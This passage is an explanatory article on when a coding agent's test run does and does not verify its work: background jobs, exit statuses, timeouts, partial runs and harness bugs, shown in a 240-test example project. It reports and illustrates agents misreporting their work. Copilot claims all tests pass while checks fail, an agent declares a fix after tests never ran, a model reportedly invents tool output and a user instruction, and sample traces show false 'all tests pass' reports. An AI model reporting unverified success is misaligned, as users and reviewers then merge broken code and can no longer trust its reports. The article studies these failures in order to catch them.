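# When a coding agent's test run does not verify its work: background jobs, interrupted runs and partial test selections

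## How a coding agent runs tests and what counts as full verification

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it and then writes a message about what it did. That message often contains a verification claim, which is a statement that the code works or that the tests pass.

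A coding agent usually runs the project's own tests. Most software projects have a suite of automated tests, small programs that each run a piece of the project's code and check the outcome. Developers routinely treat a passing suite as evidence that a change has not broken anything the tests cover. A developer who runs the suite by hand watches it start and waits for it to end, but one who delegates the job to an agent gets a one-sentence report. The agent may have completed the full run, but it may also have started the tests in the background and moved on, hit a time limit before they finished, or run only a dozen tests out of several hundred.

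All of these leave a test command in the session record, so the command's presence is weak evidence that the work was verified. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment with four coding agents. The two agents whose tool calls could be parsed ran the test suite before their final message in 288 of 288 steps, so the presence of a test run could not distinguish verified work from unverified work.

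### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in and produces only text, so the program around it, called the harness, has to run any commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model responds with a message, which ends the turn whether or not the work is finished.

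To run tests, the agent uses a shell, the program that executes typed commands. A request to Codex's shell tool contains the command and can also set a working directory and a time limit. The harness starts a process for the command. Claude Code uses a separate process for every command, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. If the command is `pytest`, a widely used test runner for Python, the runner finds the project's tests and lists them (called collection in pytest), runs them one after another and prints a summary with the counts. The process then ends and returns a number, its exit status.

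An exit status of zero means success and anything else means failure. GNU's *Exit Status* points out that this leaves one way to signal success and many codes for different kinds of failure. pytest's *Exit codes* lists seven values. pytest returns 0 when it collected all tests and they passed, and 1 when it ran them and some failed. The other five cover events such as an interruption or a run that found no tests. "All tests" here can only mean all the tests that the command selected, so a passing run of one file returns the same 0 as a passing run of the whole suite.

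Next the harness turns the outcome into text for the model, and its developers decide what to include. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a documentation page for developers building their own harness, includes sample code that returns the command's output or a timeout message. The sample leaves out the exit status, so the model has to infer success or failure from the output. The template of mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source agent, puts the exit status in a labelled field before the output, as reproduced in *miniswe scaffold*. Harnesses also limit the length of the output. Claude Code directly passes on up to roughly 30,000 characters from a successful command and roughly 10,000 from a failed one. If a successful command prints more, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file it can open.

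The model sees only this text, not the screen, the list of running processes or the test runner itself. If the text contains "240 passed", the model has good grounds for writing that the suite passed. But it can write the same sentence when the text contains only the number of a background job or the first eighty results, because nothing in the basic loop compares the final message with the tool results. In a long session, the model may also report on a test run whose original output it no longer has, since Codex replaces a conversation that has grown past a threshold with a shorter version.

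### A project with 240 tests

All the cases use one invented project, a billing program in Python. It has one required check, meaning the command and set of tests that the user, the project or its automated checks specify as mandatory. The command is `pytest` with no options, which collects 240 tests and takes six minutes. The harness limits each command to two minutes by default, and a call can raise that limit to at most ten. These are also the default limits in Claude Code.

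The user asks the agent to change how the program rounds prices, and the agent edits the rounding function in `pricing.py`. The edit does what the user wanted but breaks three tests, all in `test_statements.py`, which covers monthly statements. Pytest reaches that file in the fifth minute of the run.

Six minutes do not fit into two, so an agent that types `pytest` and leaves the limit alone will not get a complete result back from that call. It has to ask for more time. A correct full run looks like this in the trace, the ordered record of the session:

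| Step | What the agent does | Text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits `pricing.py` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 2 | Runs `pytest` with a ten-minute limit | "collected 240 items", the names of three failed tests, "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s", exit status 1 |
| 3 | Corrects `statements.py`, which still rounded the old way | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | Runs `pytest` with a ten-minute limit | "collected 240 items", "240 passed in 359.84s", exit status 0 |
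| 5 | Writes its report | Nothing; the turn ends |

And the report:

> Prices now round to the nearest cent. My first version broke three tests in `test_statements.py` because monthly statements still used the old rounding, so I fixed that. After the last edit, I ran the full suite with `pytest`, and 240 tests passed and none failed.

A reader can check every part of this message. It includes the command, so anyone can repeat the run, and the test count, so somebody who knows the project will notice if it ever drops to 12. The words "after the last edit" mean that the result applies to the code the user is about to receive.

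### What people do with the words "tests pass"

If the agent in the example had written "tests pass" while the three failures remained, the user would most likely have merged the change and the program would have started sending out wrong statements.

The amount of checking an agent's work gets before it is merged varies a great deal. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examines 6,819 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes that wait for someone to merge them) that developers on GitHub had accepted. Developers merged about three quarters of them without modification. Occasional contributors merged 19.1% of their agents' pull requests without running any automated check, and core developers merged 11.2% that way. In those cases, any testing the agent did may well have been the only testing. In another case from the study, where the checks did run, a contributor asked GitHub's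 Copilot agent to migrate a set of interface tests, and its first attempt failed the project's automated checks. Copilot pushed a new version with the message that all tests were now passing, but the checks failed again.

Human review covers some of what an agent's test run leaves unverified. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Unreviewed pull requests are not peculiar to agents, though. Within repositories that had both kinds, 28.9% of the agents' pull requests went without review, against 34.5% of the humans'. The reviewers do differ. Of the agent-written pull requests that were reviewed, 58.8% were reviewed only by other AI agents.

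*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 53% gave their agents high autonomy in testing, the largest share for any of eleven activities. Only 20% kept or audited a log of what the agent did. Such a log would show whether a test run took place. 41% said their agents often claimed to have completed work when parts were missing or broken. The respondents came from social media and a recruitment platform, so the percentages describe them rather than developers in general.

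Reviewers seem to know that an agent's work needs extra checking. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they ask for more evidence when an AI wrote the change. Respondents also gave running the code themselves a higher priority for these changes. Rahman and colleagues want review tools to visibly separate an agent's claims from human-validated evidence. Seriously misleading claims are probably rare in any one session. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection. But agents now write so much production code that a rate like that still produces many wrong reports.

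### Whether the check ran, and whether it could have found the fault

When an agent claims that the tests pass, a reader can doubt whether the check ran as claimed and whether the tests can expose the fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats these as separate properties that fail independently. It calls the first the health of the verifier's infrastructure and the second the adequacy of the oracle, which is whatever decides that an output is right or wrong. A suite that timed out on an overloaded machine and a style checker that ran on an outdated copy of the code both report a result, but neither result is evidence about the agent's code.

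A check can run without error and still miss the fault. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes an example from Django, a Python web framework. Django wraps output streams in its own object, and the task was to make an explicit call to `flush()`, which forces out buffered text, reach the underlying stream. The model Qwen3-Coder instead added a flush to the wrapper's `write()` function. The official test writes, flushes, writes again and then checks whether the underlying stream was flushed at any point. The writes had flushed it, so the test passed. The explicit flush still did nothing, and the patch also broke output objects that can write but have no `flush()`.

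METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the figure may not apply to agents in use today. It still shows that many solutions can pass the tests without being good enough to merge.

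Confusing the two doubts also misleads in the other direction, when a good grade is taken as proof that the agent checked its work. Researchers commonly grade agents with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that passing them cannot establish what the agent verified during its own run. An agent that edits the billing program correctly, never runs `pytest` and reports that all 240 tests pass has made an unfounded claim, even if the project's own checks later pass. A bad grade doesn't prove that the agent's report was false, either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent wrote that its one test passed. The code failed all three hidden tests, but the statement about the one test may still have been true.

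The subject here is whether the check ran as claimed, so test quality is relevant only where it limits what a complete run can show. That question is worth asking separately because the answer depends mostly on plain facts (which process ran, when it ended, which tests it included), and a harness can record those without judging the code. It also needs answering first, because however good the 240 tests are, they cannot catch a rounding error in a run that stopped before reaching the test file for statements.

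### Five conditions for full verification

Full verification means that the required check met all five conditions in the table. The list is a provisional way to sort cases, not an industry standard, though Jarmak and Gao make several of the same distinctions under other names.

| Condition | What breaks it | In the 240-test project |
|---|---|---|
| The check started | An error stops the runner before the first test | The edit contains a faulty import and pytest never gets to a test |
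| It finished | A timeout or cancellation, or a report written while a background job still runs | The two-minute limit ends the run after about 80 tests |
| It covered the required scope | A partial selection of tests | The agent runs only `test_pricing.py`, and its 12 tests pass |
| The agent read its result | Output that nobody opens, or that reaches the model without the decisive lines | pytest ends in the background with three failures, in a file that the agent never looks at |
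| It ran on the delivered version | An edit after the last run | All 240 tests pass, then the agent tidies up `statements.py` and breaks three |

A test process can start without running any tests. Gao describes an agent, running on the model Devstral, that edited Django's `call_command` function and used a name there that it had not imported. Django's test runner calls that function before it runs the selected tests, so both requested test suites crashed before reaching them. The agent still declared the issue fixed. Gao scores such a run as unknown because the assertion that could have failed never executed.

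Which tests an agent must run depends on what it was asked to verify. If the user had asked only for the 12 pricing tests, running those 12 would cover the required scope. A report saying "the 12 pricing tests pass" would be accurate whatever the user had asked for, but a run of those 12 does not support a claim that the whole suite passes.

A model can have a test result in its prompt and still fail to reach the right verdict. In one of Gao's experiments, models received records of finished checks and had to state both the facts and the verdict. In one group of 50 responses from the model Qwen3, 40 got the facts right, but only 32 of those also gave the right verdict. The other eight wrongly declined to judge, which is a cautious error and much less harmful than inventing a pass.

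The last condition, that the tests ran on the delivered version, is the strictest. Under Jarmak's rule, a pass for one version of the code never carries over to another, however small the difference. Gao requires the latest pass for each named check to belong to the final source, identified by a digest (a fingerprint computed from the contents of the files). This can seem pedantic when the only change is a reworded comment, which rarely breaks anything, but the agent can then say that it changed a comment after the run. More serious lapses occurred in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. Six reports on newly created software contradicted the record of the work, and in four of them the agent vouched for code, or for a path through it, that had never run in its final form.

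A run can meet all the conditions even if some tests fail. If the agent in the billing project had stopped after its first full run and reported three failures, it would have fully verified its work, even though the work was broken. A run that misses a condition may still show that the suite fails, but it can't show that the suite passes. One failure among the first 80 tests is enough to show that the suite does not pass on that version of the code, but if all 80 pass, any of the other 160 could still fail. An incomplete run without failures is therefore best treated as having no verdict, and Jarmak gives such runs a separate status, "indeterminate".

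Even a complete test run can mislead when its outcome depends on the machine rather than the code. Jarmak cites Ge and Zhang's study of automated builds in 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran only 3.2% of the builds on unchanged code, presumably the ones they had reason to distrust, and 67.7% of those gave a different result.

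## Commands run in the background

An agent that has to run the billing project's six-minute test suite can ask for a longer tool call, or it can run the tests as a background job, which continues after the call that started it returns. The agent can then do other work while the tests run. But the call returns before there is any test result, and what it returns can look like success.

### What the shell's zero means

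In a Unix shell, an ampersand at the end of a command runs it in the background. According to *Lists of Commands*, part of GNU's manual for the Bash shell, the shell then does not wait for the command to finish and returns a status of 0. Because this status comes from the shell rather than from pytest, `pytest &` returns 0 even if every test later fails or pytest isn't installed.

Agents often put `nohup` in front of a background command. It makes the command ignore the signal that a closing terminal sends, so the job can outlive the session, but the shell still returns an exit status of zero when it starts the job.

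The ampersand can also put more than the last command in the background. According to a comment on the issue tracker of the Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix shells, nearly all shells apply it to the whole chain of commands joined by `&&` and `||`. The commenter knew of one exception, zsh. If an agent types `mypy . && pytest &`, the type checker runs in the background along with the tests, and the zero exit status doesn't show whether either passed.

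The shell's `wait` command recovers a background job's real exit status. After the job starts, `$!` holds its process number, and `wait $!` pauses until the job ends, then returns the job's exit status. The Open Group's *wait* specifies that `wait` without a number pauses until all known jobs have ended and then returns zero, so `pytest & wait` takes the full six minutes and still hides the three failures. If the number doesn't belong to a job that the current shell started, `wait` returns 127. This can easily happen in Claude Code, which runs every command in a separate process, so a job started in one call doesn't belong to the shell in a later call.

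With the edit that breaks three tests, the variants compare as follows:

| What the agent types | When the call returns | Exit status | What the status shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pytest` | After six minutes | 1 | Some tests failed |
| `pytest &` | At once | 0 | The shell launched a job |
| `pytest & wait` | After six minutes | 0 | All background jobs have ended |
| `pytest & wait $!` | After six minutes | 1 | Some tests failed |
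| `wait 48213` in a later call | At once | 127 | This shell does not know the job |

A background job has to write its exit status to a file so that a later call can read it. The command `(pytest > test.log 2>&1; echo $? > test.status) &` saves the output in one file and the exit status in another. If a later call doesn't find `test.status`, there is no result yet. The agent should delete any old `test.status` before starting the job, or it may read the status of an earlier run.

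### How Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI handle long commands

Many harnesses have their own background feature, which tracks the job for the agent. Claude Code's shell tool, for example, has a `run_in_background` option. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that the call immediately returns a task ID and the output goes to a file, which the model can open later. The page lists test runners among the commands commonly run this way. A user can also press Ctrl+B to move a running command to the background.

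A command can move to the background without the agent asking for it. According to Anthropic's tools reference, Claude Code normally moves a foreground command to the background, rather than stopping it, when it reaches its time limit. If an agent runs `pytest` with the default two-minute limit and the tests take longer, it gets a clear message that the command "did not complete within its 120s timeout" and is now running in the background. The message includes the task ID and the location of the output file. A longer limit does not always prevent the move, because shell commands run by background subagents, which are helper agents that work alongside the main one, go to the background after three minutes. Anthropic (2026) extended this rule to all model providers in November. If a subagent runs the billing suite with a ten-minute limit, the suite still moves to the background halfway through.

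When a background job ends, Claude Code adds a notice to the conversation. Claude Code Anatomy's *Task Management*, an unofficial description of the program, gives the example `Background command "npm test" completed (exit code 0)`. That notice also includes the task ID and a status field but no test output, so the model has to open the file to see any counts. Claude Code's Monitor tool instead passes on each line of output as it arrives. By default a watch lasts five minutes, so it would end a minute before the billing suite finishes. The model then gets a notice and can restart the watch.

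Whether an unfinished job continues depends on what started it and how the session is running. A job started from the main conversation keeps running after the agent's final response, and Claude Code cleans it up when the program exits. A job started by a foreground subagent stops as soon as the subagent finishes. Anthropic's changelog also lists a feature that ends idle background commands when memory is low.

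The riskiest setting is `claude -p`, which runs a prompt without an interactive session and is popular in scripts. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code terminates a background shell in this mode about five seconds after the final result, once its input has closed. An agent might start the six-minute suite in the background and finish by truthfully writing that the tests are still running. Claude Code would then terminate the tests before they produced a result.

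In Codex CLI, any command may keep running after the tool call that started it returns. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes the "unified exec" tool as stable and on by default except on Windows. The source code change *chore: align unified_exec* shows that the tool `exec_command` takes a command and a `yield_time_ms` value, which sets how long the harness waits before returning control to the model. If the command is still running then, the model gets the output so far and a session number. It can pass that number to a second tool, `write_stdin`, to type into the program or, by sending nothing, to collect new output. pi.dev's *pi unified exec*, a third-party package whose tools have the same names, follows the same pattern and also copies all output to a log file, so the full output remains available even after the model's copy is truncated.

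This design relies on the model to notice that the process is still running and poll again. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives five minutes as the default maximum for an empty poll, so a single poll cannot cover the billing suite's full run. If the user interrupts the agent, the tests keep running. A March 2026 change to Codex, listed in the fork *Agent IDE* (2026), preserves background terminals on interrupt and names the command that ends them `/stop`.

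In Google's Gemini CLI, the `is_background` option moves a process to the background right after it starts. Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* lists what the tool returns, including the output, an exit code and the process numbers of any background jobs. An older version of the Gemini CLI documentation recommends checking the error output and the exit code to determine whether a command succeeded. That works for a foreground command, but when a command ends in an ampersand, the shell returns zero regardless of how the job ends. The process numbers are more useful here, because any number listed means the call left something running. The agent can then use ordinary shell commands to check on the process and, if it sent the output to a file, to read the log. A job started with `nohup` can keep running after the session ends.

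Another agent, OpenClaw, gives a less ambiguous return value, according to its *background process* documentation. A call that goes to the background returns the status "running", a session ID and the most recent output. A model can still ignore that status, but it is unlikely to mistake it for a pass.

### Four ways to misreport a background run

The simplest mistake is never to read the output. Here the agent has just made the edit to `pricing.py` that breaks three tests:

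| Time | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Runs `nohup pytest > test.log 2>&1 & echo $!` | "48213", exit status 0 |
| 0:20 | Adds an entry to the changelog | Confirmation of the edit |
| 2:00 | Reports: "Prices now round to the nearest cent, and all tests pass." | Nothing; the turn ends |
| 6:01 | Nothing | Nothing, but the last line of `test.log` is now "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" |

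When the agent reported success, about 80 tests had run and the three failures had not happened yet. The agent had no basis for the claim, which turned out to be false four minutes later. Even if the edit had been harmless and the claim had turned out true, the agent would have had no better grounds for it. You can see the mistake in the trace, because no call after the first one opens `test.log`. Someone who only skims the session will see a pytest command with exit status 0, followed by a report of success.

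An agent can also open the log too early. After two minutes, the file might contain "collected 240 items" and a row of dots, one for each test that has passed. pytest prints its count of passes and failures only at the end, so if that line is missing, the run is still going. A model that searches for the word "failed" will not find it and may conclude that the tests passed. The log can also lag behind the run, because programs often buffer their output when they write to a file.

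A completion notice is better evidence than a partial log, but it can mislead an agent that sees nothing else. For a plain `pytest` in the billing project, "completed (exit code 0)" means that the tests it selected passed. The notice doesn't include the number of tests, so the agent cannot tell whether 240 tests ran or 12 without opening the output or checking the command. The notice may not contain the whole command, because Anthropic changed Claude Code in November to show the model only the start and end of commands longer than 1,000 characters.

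The exit code in a notice also depends on how the command is written. If an agent uses `run_in_background` and ends the command with an ampersand as well, the harness tracks a shell that starts pytest and immediately exits with 0. A completion notice can then arrive within a second, while pytest still has six minutes left to run.

The last mistake, editing code while the tests run, is harder to see because the agent may still wait for the run to finish and read every line of output. For example, the agent starts the suite, then tidies up `statements.py` and breaks monthly statements while the tests are running. pytest imports the test files during collection, and they import the project's modules, which Python normally loads once and keeps in memory. When the tests in `test_statements.py` run four minutes after the edit, they will most likely use the old code. The log ends with "240 passed",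 although the version on disk would fail three tests.

Some tests may use the new code during the same run. A test that launches the billing program as a separate process runs whatever code is on disk when the process starts. Jest, a test runner for JavaScript, loads the project's modules afresh for each test file, so an edit halfway through can cause one run to test two versions. The result then doesn't describe any single version of the code. An edit made after the run also makes the result out of date, but that result still describes one version. The agent can avoid mixing versions by waiting for the run to end before editing, or by testing a separate checkout of a committed version while it edits the original.

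### A background run that does verify the work

In the next trace, the agent uses Claude Code's background option and waits for both results:

| Time | What happens | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent runs `pytest` with `run_in_background` | A task ID; the output goes to a file |
| 0:10 | It reads the project's documentation on rounding but edits nothing | The text of the page |
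| 0:40 | It tells the user that the full suite is running and there is no result yet | Nothing; the turn ends |
| 6:01 | The run ends | A notice with exit code 1 |
| 6:05 | The agent opens the output file | "collected 240 items", three failed tests, "3 failed, 237 passed in 361.20s" |
| 7:00 | It corrects `statements.py` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 7:05 | It starts `pytest` in the background again and edits nothing | A new task ID |
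| 13:05 | The second run ends | A notice with exit code 0 |
| 13:10 | The agent opens the new output file | "collected 240 items", "240 passed in 359.84s" |
| 13:30 | It reports the command, the count and the fact that the run followed the last edit | Nothing; the turn ends |

The message at 0:40 is honest and useful. An agent can send an update before the tests finish, as long as it doesn't claim they have passed. But this trace needs an interactive session. With `claude -p`, the message at 0:40 could be the final result, and the tests would stop a few seconds later. In that mode the agent should run the suite in the foreground with a ten-minute limit.

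In the same sequence in Codex, the agent would poll instead of receiving notices, calling `write_stdin` with the session number until a response showed that the process had exited. It would also need the earlier output, since the last response may contain only the final lines.

### When the harness gets the status wrong

An agent can follow the right steps and still get wrong information. In *Terminal Command Tool Prematurely Reports Completion*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a terminal tool that returned only a shell prompt and the words "Command completed" while the command was still running and printing output. The report concerns a version from July 2025. If the command is a test run, the missing test output is the model's only clue that something is wrong.

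Google's Antigravity, another agent-based coding tool, has had the opposite problem. The forum post *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING"* describes background commands that had visibly finished in the terminal. Each time the agent checked their status, it got "RUNNING" with no output, until the user cancelled it by hand. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, another user saw "49 passed in 10.45s" on the screen while Antigravity still showed the task as running. These errors are less dangerous for verification than a false "completed" because they hide a result that exists, but they force the agent to either wait forever or report without a result.

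Sometimes a background job finishes normally but the agent does not resume. In *Error resuming chat after long background Shell finishes*, a Cursor user who had the agent watch long automated checks reports that the conversation failed to resume when the background command completed. It resumed normally after short jobs, and after long ones once the user clicked a button. If the user had walked away, the agent's last message would have been one written before the result came in.

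Background jobs can also stop before they finish. Aident's *Claude Code Background Task Dies at 30 Minutes?* discusses an August 2026 report in which Claude Code's background tasks received termination signals exactly 1,800 seconds apart. Some of the reporter's tasks ran past that point, so the cause was unclear. After the version in the report, Claude Code added a documented time limit for background commands in unattended sessions, with a notice that tells the model why the command stopped.

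These are individual complaints about particular versions, so they can't show how often such problems happen, and several of the bugs may have been fixed. They do show that a harness's status label can be wrong in both directions, so an agent has good reason to check the last line of the test runner's output before reporting anything. Some users have built their own safeguards. The blog post *Making Claude Code background tasks observable* outlines a script that watches background sessions, saves their output when they end and inserts it into the conversation, so the model gets the result whether or not it requests it.

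### Why agents still need background runs

Agents can't run every command in the foreground. A development server runs until somebody stops it, so a foreground call that starts one never returns, and an agent testing a web page has to keep the server running during the tests. Some test suites also take too long. For example, a forty-minute suite can't finish within Claude Code's usual ten-minute cap on foreground commands.

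Background runs also save time. *Background Terminal* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends them in Codex for long builds and test suites, so that the agent can do unrelated work in the meantime. The agent can safely write release notes during a test run, for example, but editing the code under test makes the result unreliable.

Claude Code users can disable the feature by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS=1`. A command that reaches its time limit then stops instead of moving to the background, so the default limit would cut the billing suite short.

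## Interrupted and timed-out runs

If Claude Code stops `pytest` at the default two-minute limit, about 160 of the billing project's 240 tests never run. Time limits aren't the only thing that can end a run early. The user may interrupt it, the operating system may kill a process that uses too much memory, or the harness may cancel a call because a neighbouring one failed. The agent can also lose its sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which its commands run. The typical signs are:

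| What ends the run | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| The harness's time limit | Partial output and a timeout message, sometimes with exit status 124, 137 or 143 |
| Ctrl+C in the terminal where pytest runs | A `KeyboardInterrupt` banner, a count of the tests so far and exit status 2 |
| A shortage of memory | Output that breaks off, often the word "Killed", and exit status 137 |
| The failure of a parallel call | An empty result or the word "Cancelled" |
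| The loss of the sandbox | A connection error, on this call and perhaps on every later one |

### Signals and pytest's exit codes

Most of these numbers come from signals, notifications that the operating system delivers to a process. Ctrl+C sends `INT`, which is signal 2. `TERM`, signal 15, asks a process to end, and `KILL`, signal 9, ends it without letting it respond. According to GNU's manual, when a signal ends a command, Bash adds 128 to the signal's number and returns the sum. *Reserved Exit Codes*, a reference table for shell scripts, lists 130 for Ctrl+C and 137 for `kill -9`. By the same rule, `TERM` gives 143.

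pytest doesn't follow this pattern for Ctrl+C. Python turns `INT` into an exception, and pytest's source code shows that the runner catches it, finishes in an orderly way and returns 2 instead of 130. `TERM` gets no such treatment, as pytest's *About fixtures* explains. It ends the process on the spot, so pytest prints no summary line.

The seven exit codes in pytest's documentation bear on the billing project's required check as follows:

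| Exit status | Meaning in pytest | What it shows about the required check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every selected test passed | It passed, if the command selected all 240 tests |
| 1 | At least one test failed | It failed, even if the run stopped early |
| 2 | Something interrupted the run | No verdict, unless a test had already failed |
| 3 | pytest had an internal error | No verdict, unless a test had already failed |
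| 4 | The command contained a usage error | No verdict, because no test ran |
| 5 | pytest found no tests | No verdict, because no test ran |
| 6 | The run exceeded the allowed number of warnings | The summary line has the test results |

A test run that exits with status 1 may be incomplete. With the option `-x`, pytest stops at the first failure and returns 1. In the billing project, it would report one broken test in `test_statements.py` and never reach the other two broken tests. The agent would know that the suite fails, but not how many tests fail.

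Pytest also returns exit status 2 when it can't import a test file, and it normally stops before running any tests. An agent that mistakes this for an interruption such as Ctrl+C may overlook a broken import in its own edit. Pytest's source code also allows an unfinished run to return 0, because code inside a test suite can end the session and choose the exit status. This is probably rare, but an exit status of 0 is most convincing when the output also shows that all the tests ran.

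Other test runners use different exit codes. Debian's *results.py*, a copy of a file from Python's own test runner, uses 130 for an interruption, 2 for a bad test and 4 for a run without tests. An agent that has learned pytest's codes would misread all three.

### Time limits inside the command

An agent can set its own limit by putting `timeout`, a standard Linux command, in front of the test command. GNU's *timeout* gives 124 as the usual exit status when the limit strikes. `timeout` sends `TERM` unless the user chooses another signal, and the option `--preserve-status` makes it return the command's own exit status instead of 124. A two-minute limit on the billing suite could therefore end in any of these ways:

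| What the agent types | Last line of test output | Exit status |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout 120 pytest` | A row of dots | 124 |
| `timeout -s INT 120 pytest` | "80 passed in 120.02s" | 124 |
| `timeout --preserve-status 120 pytest` | A row of dots | 143 |
| `timeout --preserve-status -s INT 120 pytest` | "80 passed in 120.02s" | 2 |
| `timeout -s KILL 120 pytest` | A row of dots | 137 |

The output that ends in "80 passed" is the most misleading. When `INT` stops pytest, pytest still prints its usual summary, which counts the tests that passed so far and leaves out the other 160. An agent that only looks for a final count, or searches for "failed", will take this for a complete run. It can catch the mistake by comparing the 80 with "collected 240 items" at the top of the output. The `KeyboardInterrupt` banner and the nonzero exit status are further clues.

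Exit status 124 from `timeout` means that the time limit passed, but the command may still have run to completion. In one of GNU's examples, a program ignores the signal and finishes normally, and `timeout` still returns 124. So the agent has to check the test output as well.

Exit status 137 is harder to interpret because it can come from `timeout`, from a person typing `kill -9` or from Linux killing a process to free memory. GNU warns that `timeout` also ends with 137 if somebody kills `timeout` itself, in which case the tests may still be running. `KILL` also doesn't always produce 137. In a 2021 bug report to GNU, a user pointed out that `timeout --foreground` returned 124 after sending `KILL`.

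A test run can also look complete despite a memory shortage. If Linux kills a program that a test launched, pytest keeps running and will probably record an ordinary test failure. The agent may then look for a bug in code that only needed more memory.

### Why 80 passes are no verdict

In this trace, the harness stops commands at their limit, and the agent has just made the edit that breaks three tests:

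| Step | What the agent does | Text that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edits `pricing.py` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 2 | Runs `pytest` with the default limit | "collected 240 items", 80 dots, "[ 33%]", "Command timed out after 120 seconds" |
| 3 | Reports: "Prices now round to the nearest cent, and the tests pass." | Nothing; the turn ends |

The report is more than a slight exaggeration, even though every test that ran passed. If the agent had corrected `statements.py` before the run, the first 80 tests would still have passed and the harness would have returned the same text. The user therefore can't tell from the output up to the two-minute mark whether the agent is handing over the broken version or the correct one.

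Reporting that the tests fail would be just as unfounded. No test failed, and the run would have timed out on the unedited program too, because the suite always takes six minutes. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure may undo a good edit or start repairing code that works.

What the run does support is the narrower claim that 80 particular tests pass on this version. How reassuring that is depends on what the remaining tests cover. An accurate report would be:

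> I changed the rounding in `pricing.py` and ran `pytest`, but the two-minute limit stopped it after 80 of 240 tests. Those 80 passed. The others, including all of `test_statements.py`, have not run on this version.

It would be better still to run the suite again with a ten-minute limit before reporting anything.

Some timeouts point to a fault. If an edit creates an endless loop, one test hangs until the time limit, and the output stops at that test instead of growing steadily. A separate limit for each test lets the run report the hang as a result for that test. In *pytest overall execution timeout option*, a 2016 discussion on the pytest-dev mailing list, a contributor describes how the pytest-timeout plugin does this on Unix. By default, it raises a failure inside the test that has overrun, the normal clean-up follows, and the rest of the suite can continue. The contributor adds that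 this works most of the time, but some code cannot be interrupted this way.

### Cancelled parallel calls

Some harnesses let the model make several tool calls at once. An agent in the billing project might request the type checker `mypy` and `pytest` together. According to yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page that collects user reports, an error in one such call made Claude Code cancel the others. If `mypy` found a type error after ten seconds, `pytest` would stop after a few tests. The model would then get an empty result or a "Cancelled" notice instead of the test output.

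The page points to GitHub issues in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote as if the missing calls had succeeded. One issue describes invented tool output and an invented user instruction. In another, the model began describing results before the parallel tasks had finished. Some users said the problem went away when they switched back to Opus 4.7.

The evidence is thin because the reports concern one model around June 2026, the two issues had 15 and 11 reactions at the time, and yurukusa sells a handbook about false claims of success. But such a case is easy to recognise in a trace, because the supposed test output appears in the model's message and not in any tool result. The simple remedy is to run the cancelled command again by itself. yurukusa also advises against large parallel batches that include commands likely to fail.

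### A hidden check that used up the time

An agent can run out of time even if its tests are fast. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) used 112 real security bugs to study how a benchmark's set-up distorts its scores. Many of their runs with Claude Code took far longer than the builds and tests could explain, by tens of minutes in some cases. When they typed the same commands into a shell in the same container, each took less than a second.

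The cause was a safety check that Claude Code made before every shell command by sending a request to a second, smaller model. Le and colleagues had routed all model traffic through a proxy, and the proxy had no route for that model's name. Each request therefore hung for about 120 seconds before Claude Code allowed the command, which then ran normally. Thirty shell commands added about an hour to a run. None of this appeared in the agent's transcript. The researchers found the cause by comparing running times with the proxy's logs, and they fixed it with an environment variable that sent the check to a model the proxy could reach.

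The missing route was specific to this set-up, so most Claude Code users will never see this delay. But other delays can also use up a session's time, and they add up fastest in large projects, where an agent has to run many commands. If time runs out before the agent can test its work, the result looks like that of a model that couldn't solve the task. Le and colleagues recommend treating such a run as invalid instead of scoring it as a failure, and they ask benchmark designers to label timeouts and pipeline errors separately from failed tests. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests that buyers of AI patching tools ask vendors how they counted timeouts and pipeline errors.

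The study also describes a correct patch that the researchers' own grading program scored as a failure without running the maintainers' test. The agent had fixed a flaw in Fiber, a web framework, and had also rewritten one of the project's tests. When the grading program tried to add the maintainers' version of that test, the two sets of changes conflicted. Such conflicts appeared in up to about 32% of cases in a complete run of the benchmark.

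### How agents end a run that they could not verify

*Knowing When to Stop* describes a benchmark, ImpasseBench, that deliberately puts agents in this position. The researchers took 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects, all of them solvable, and injected one of twelve faults into the environment:

| Kind of fault | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
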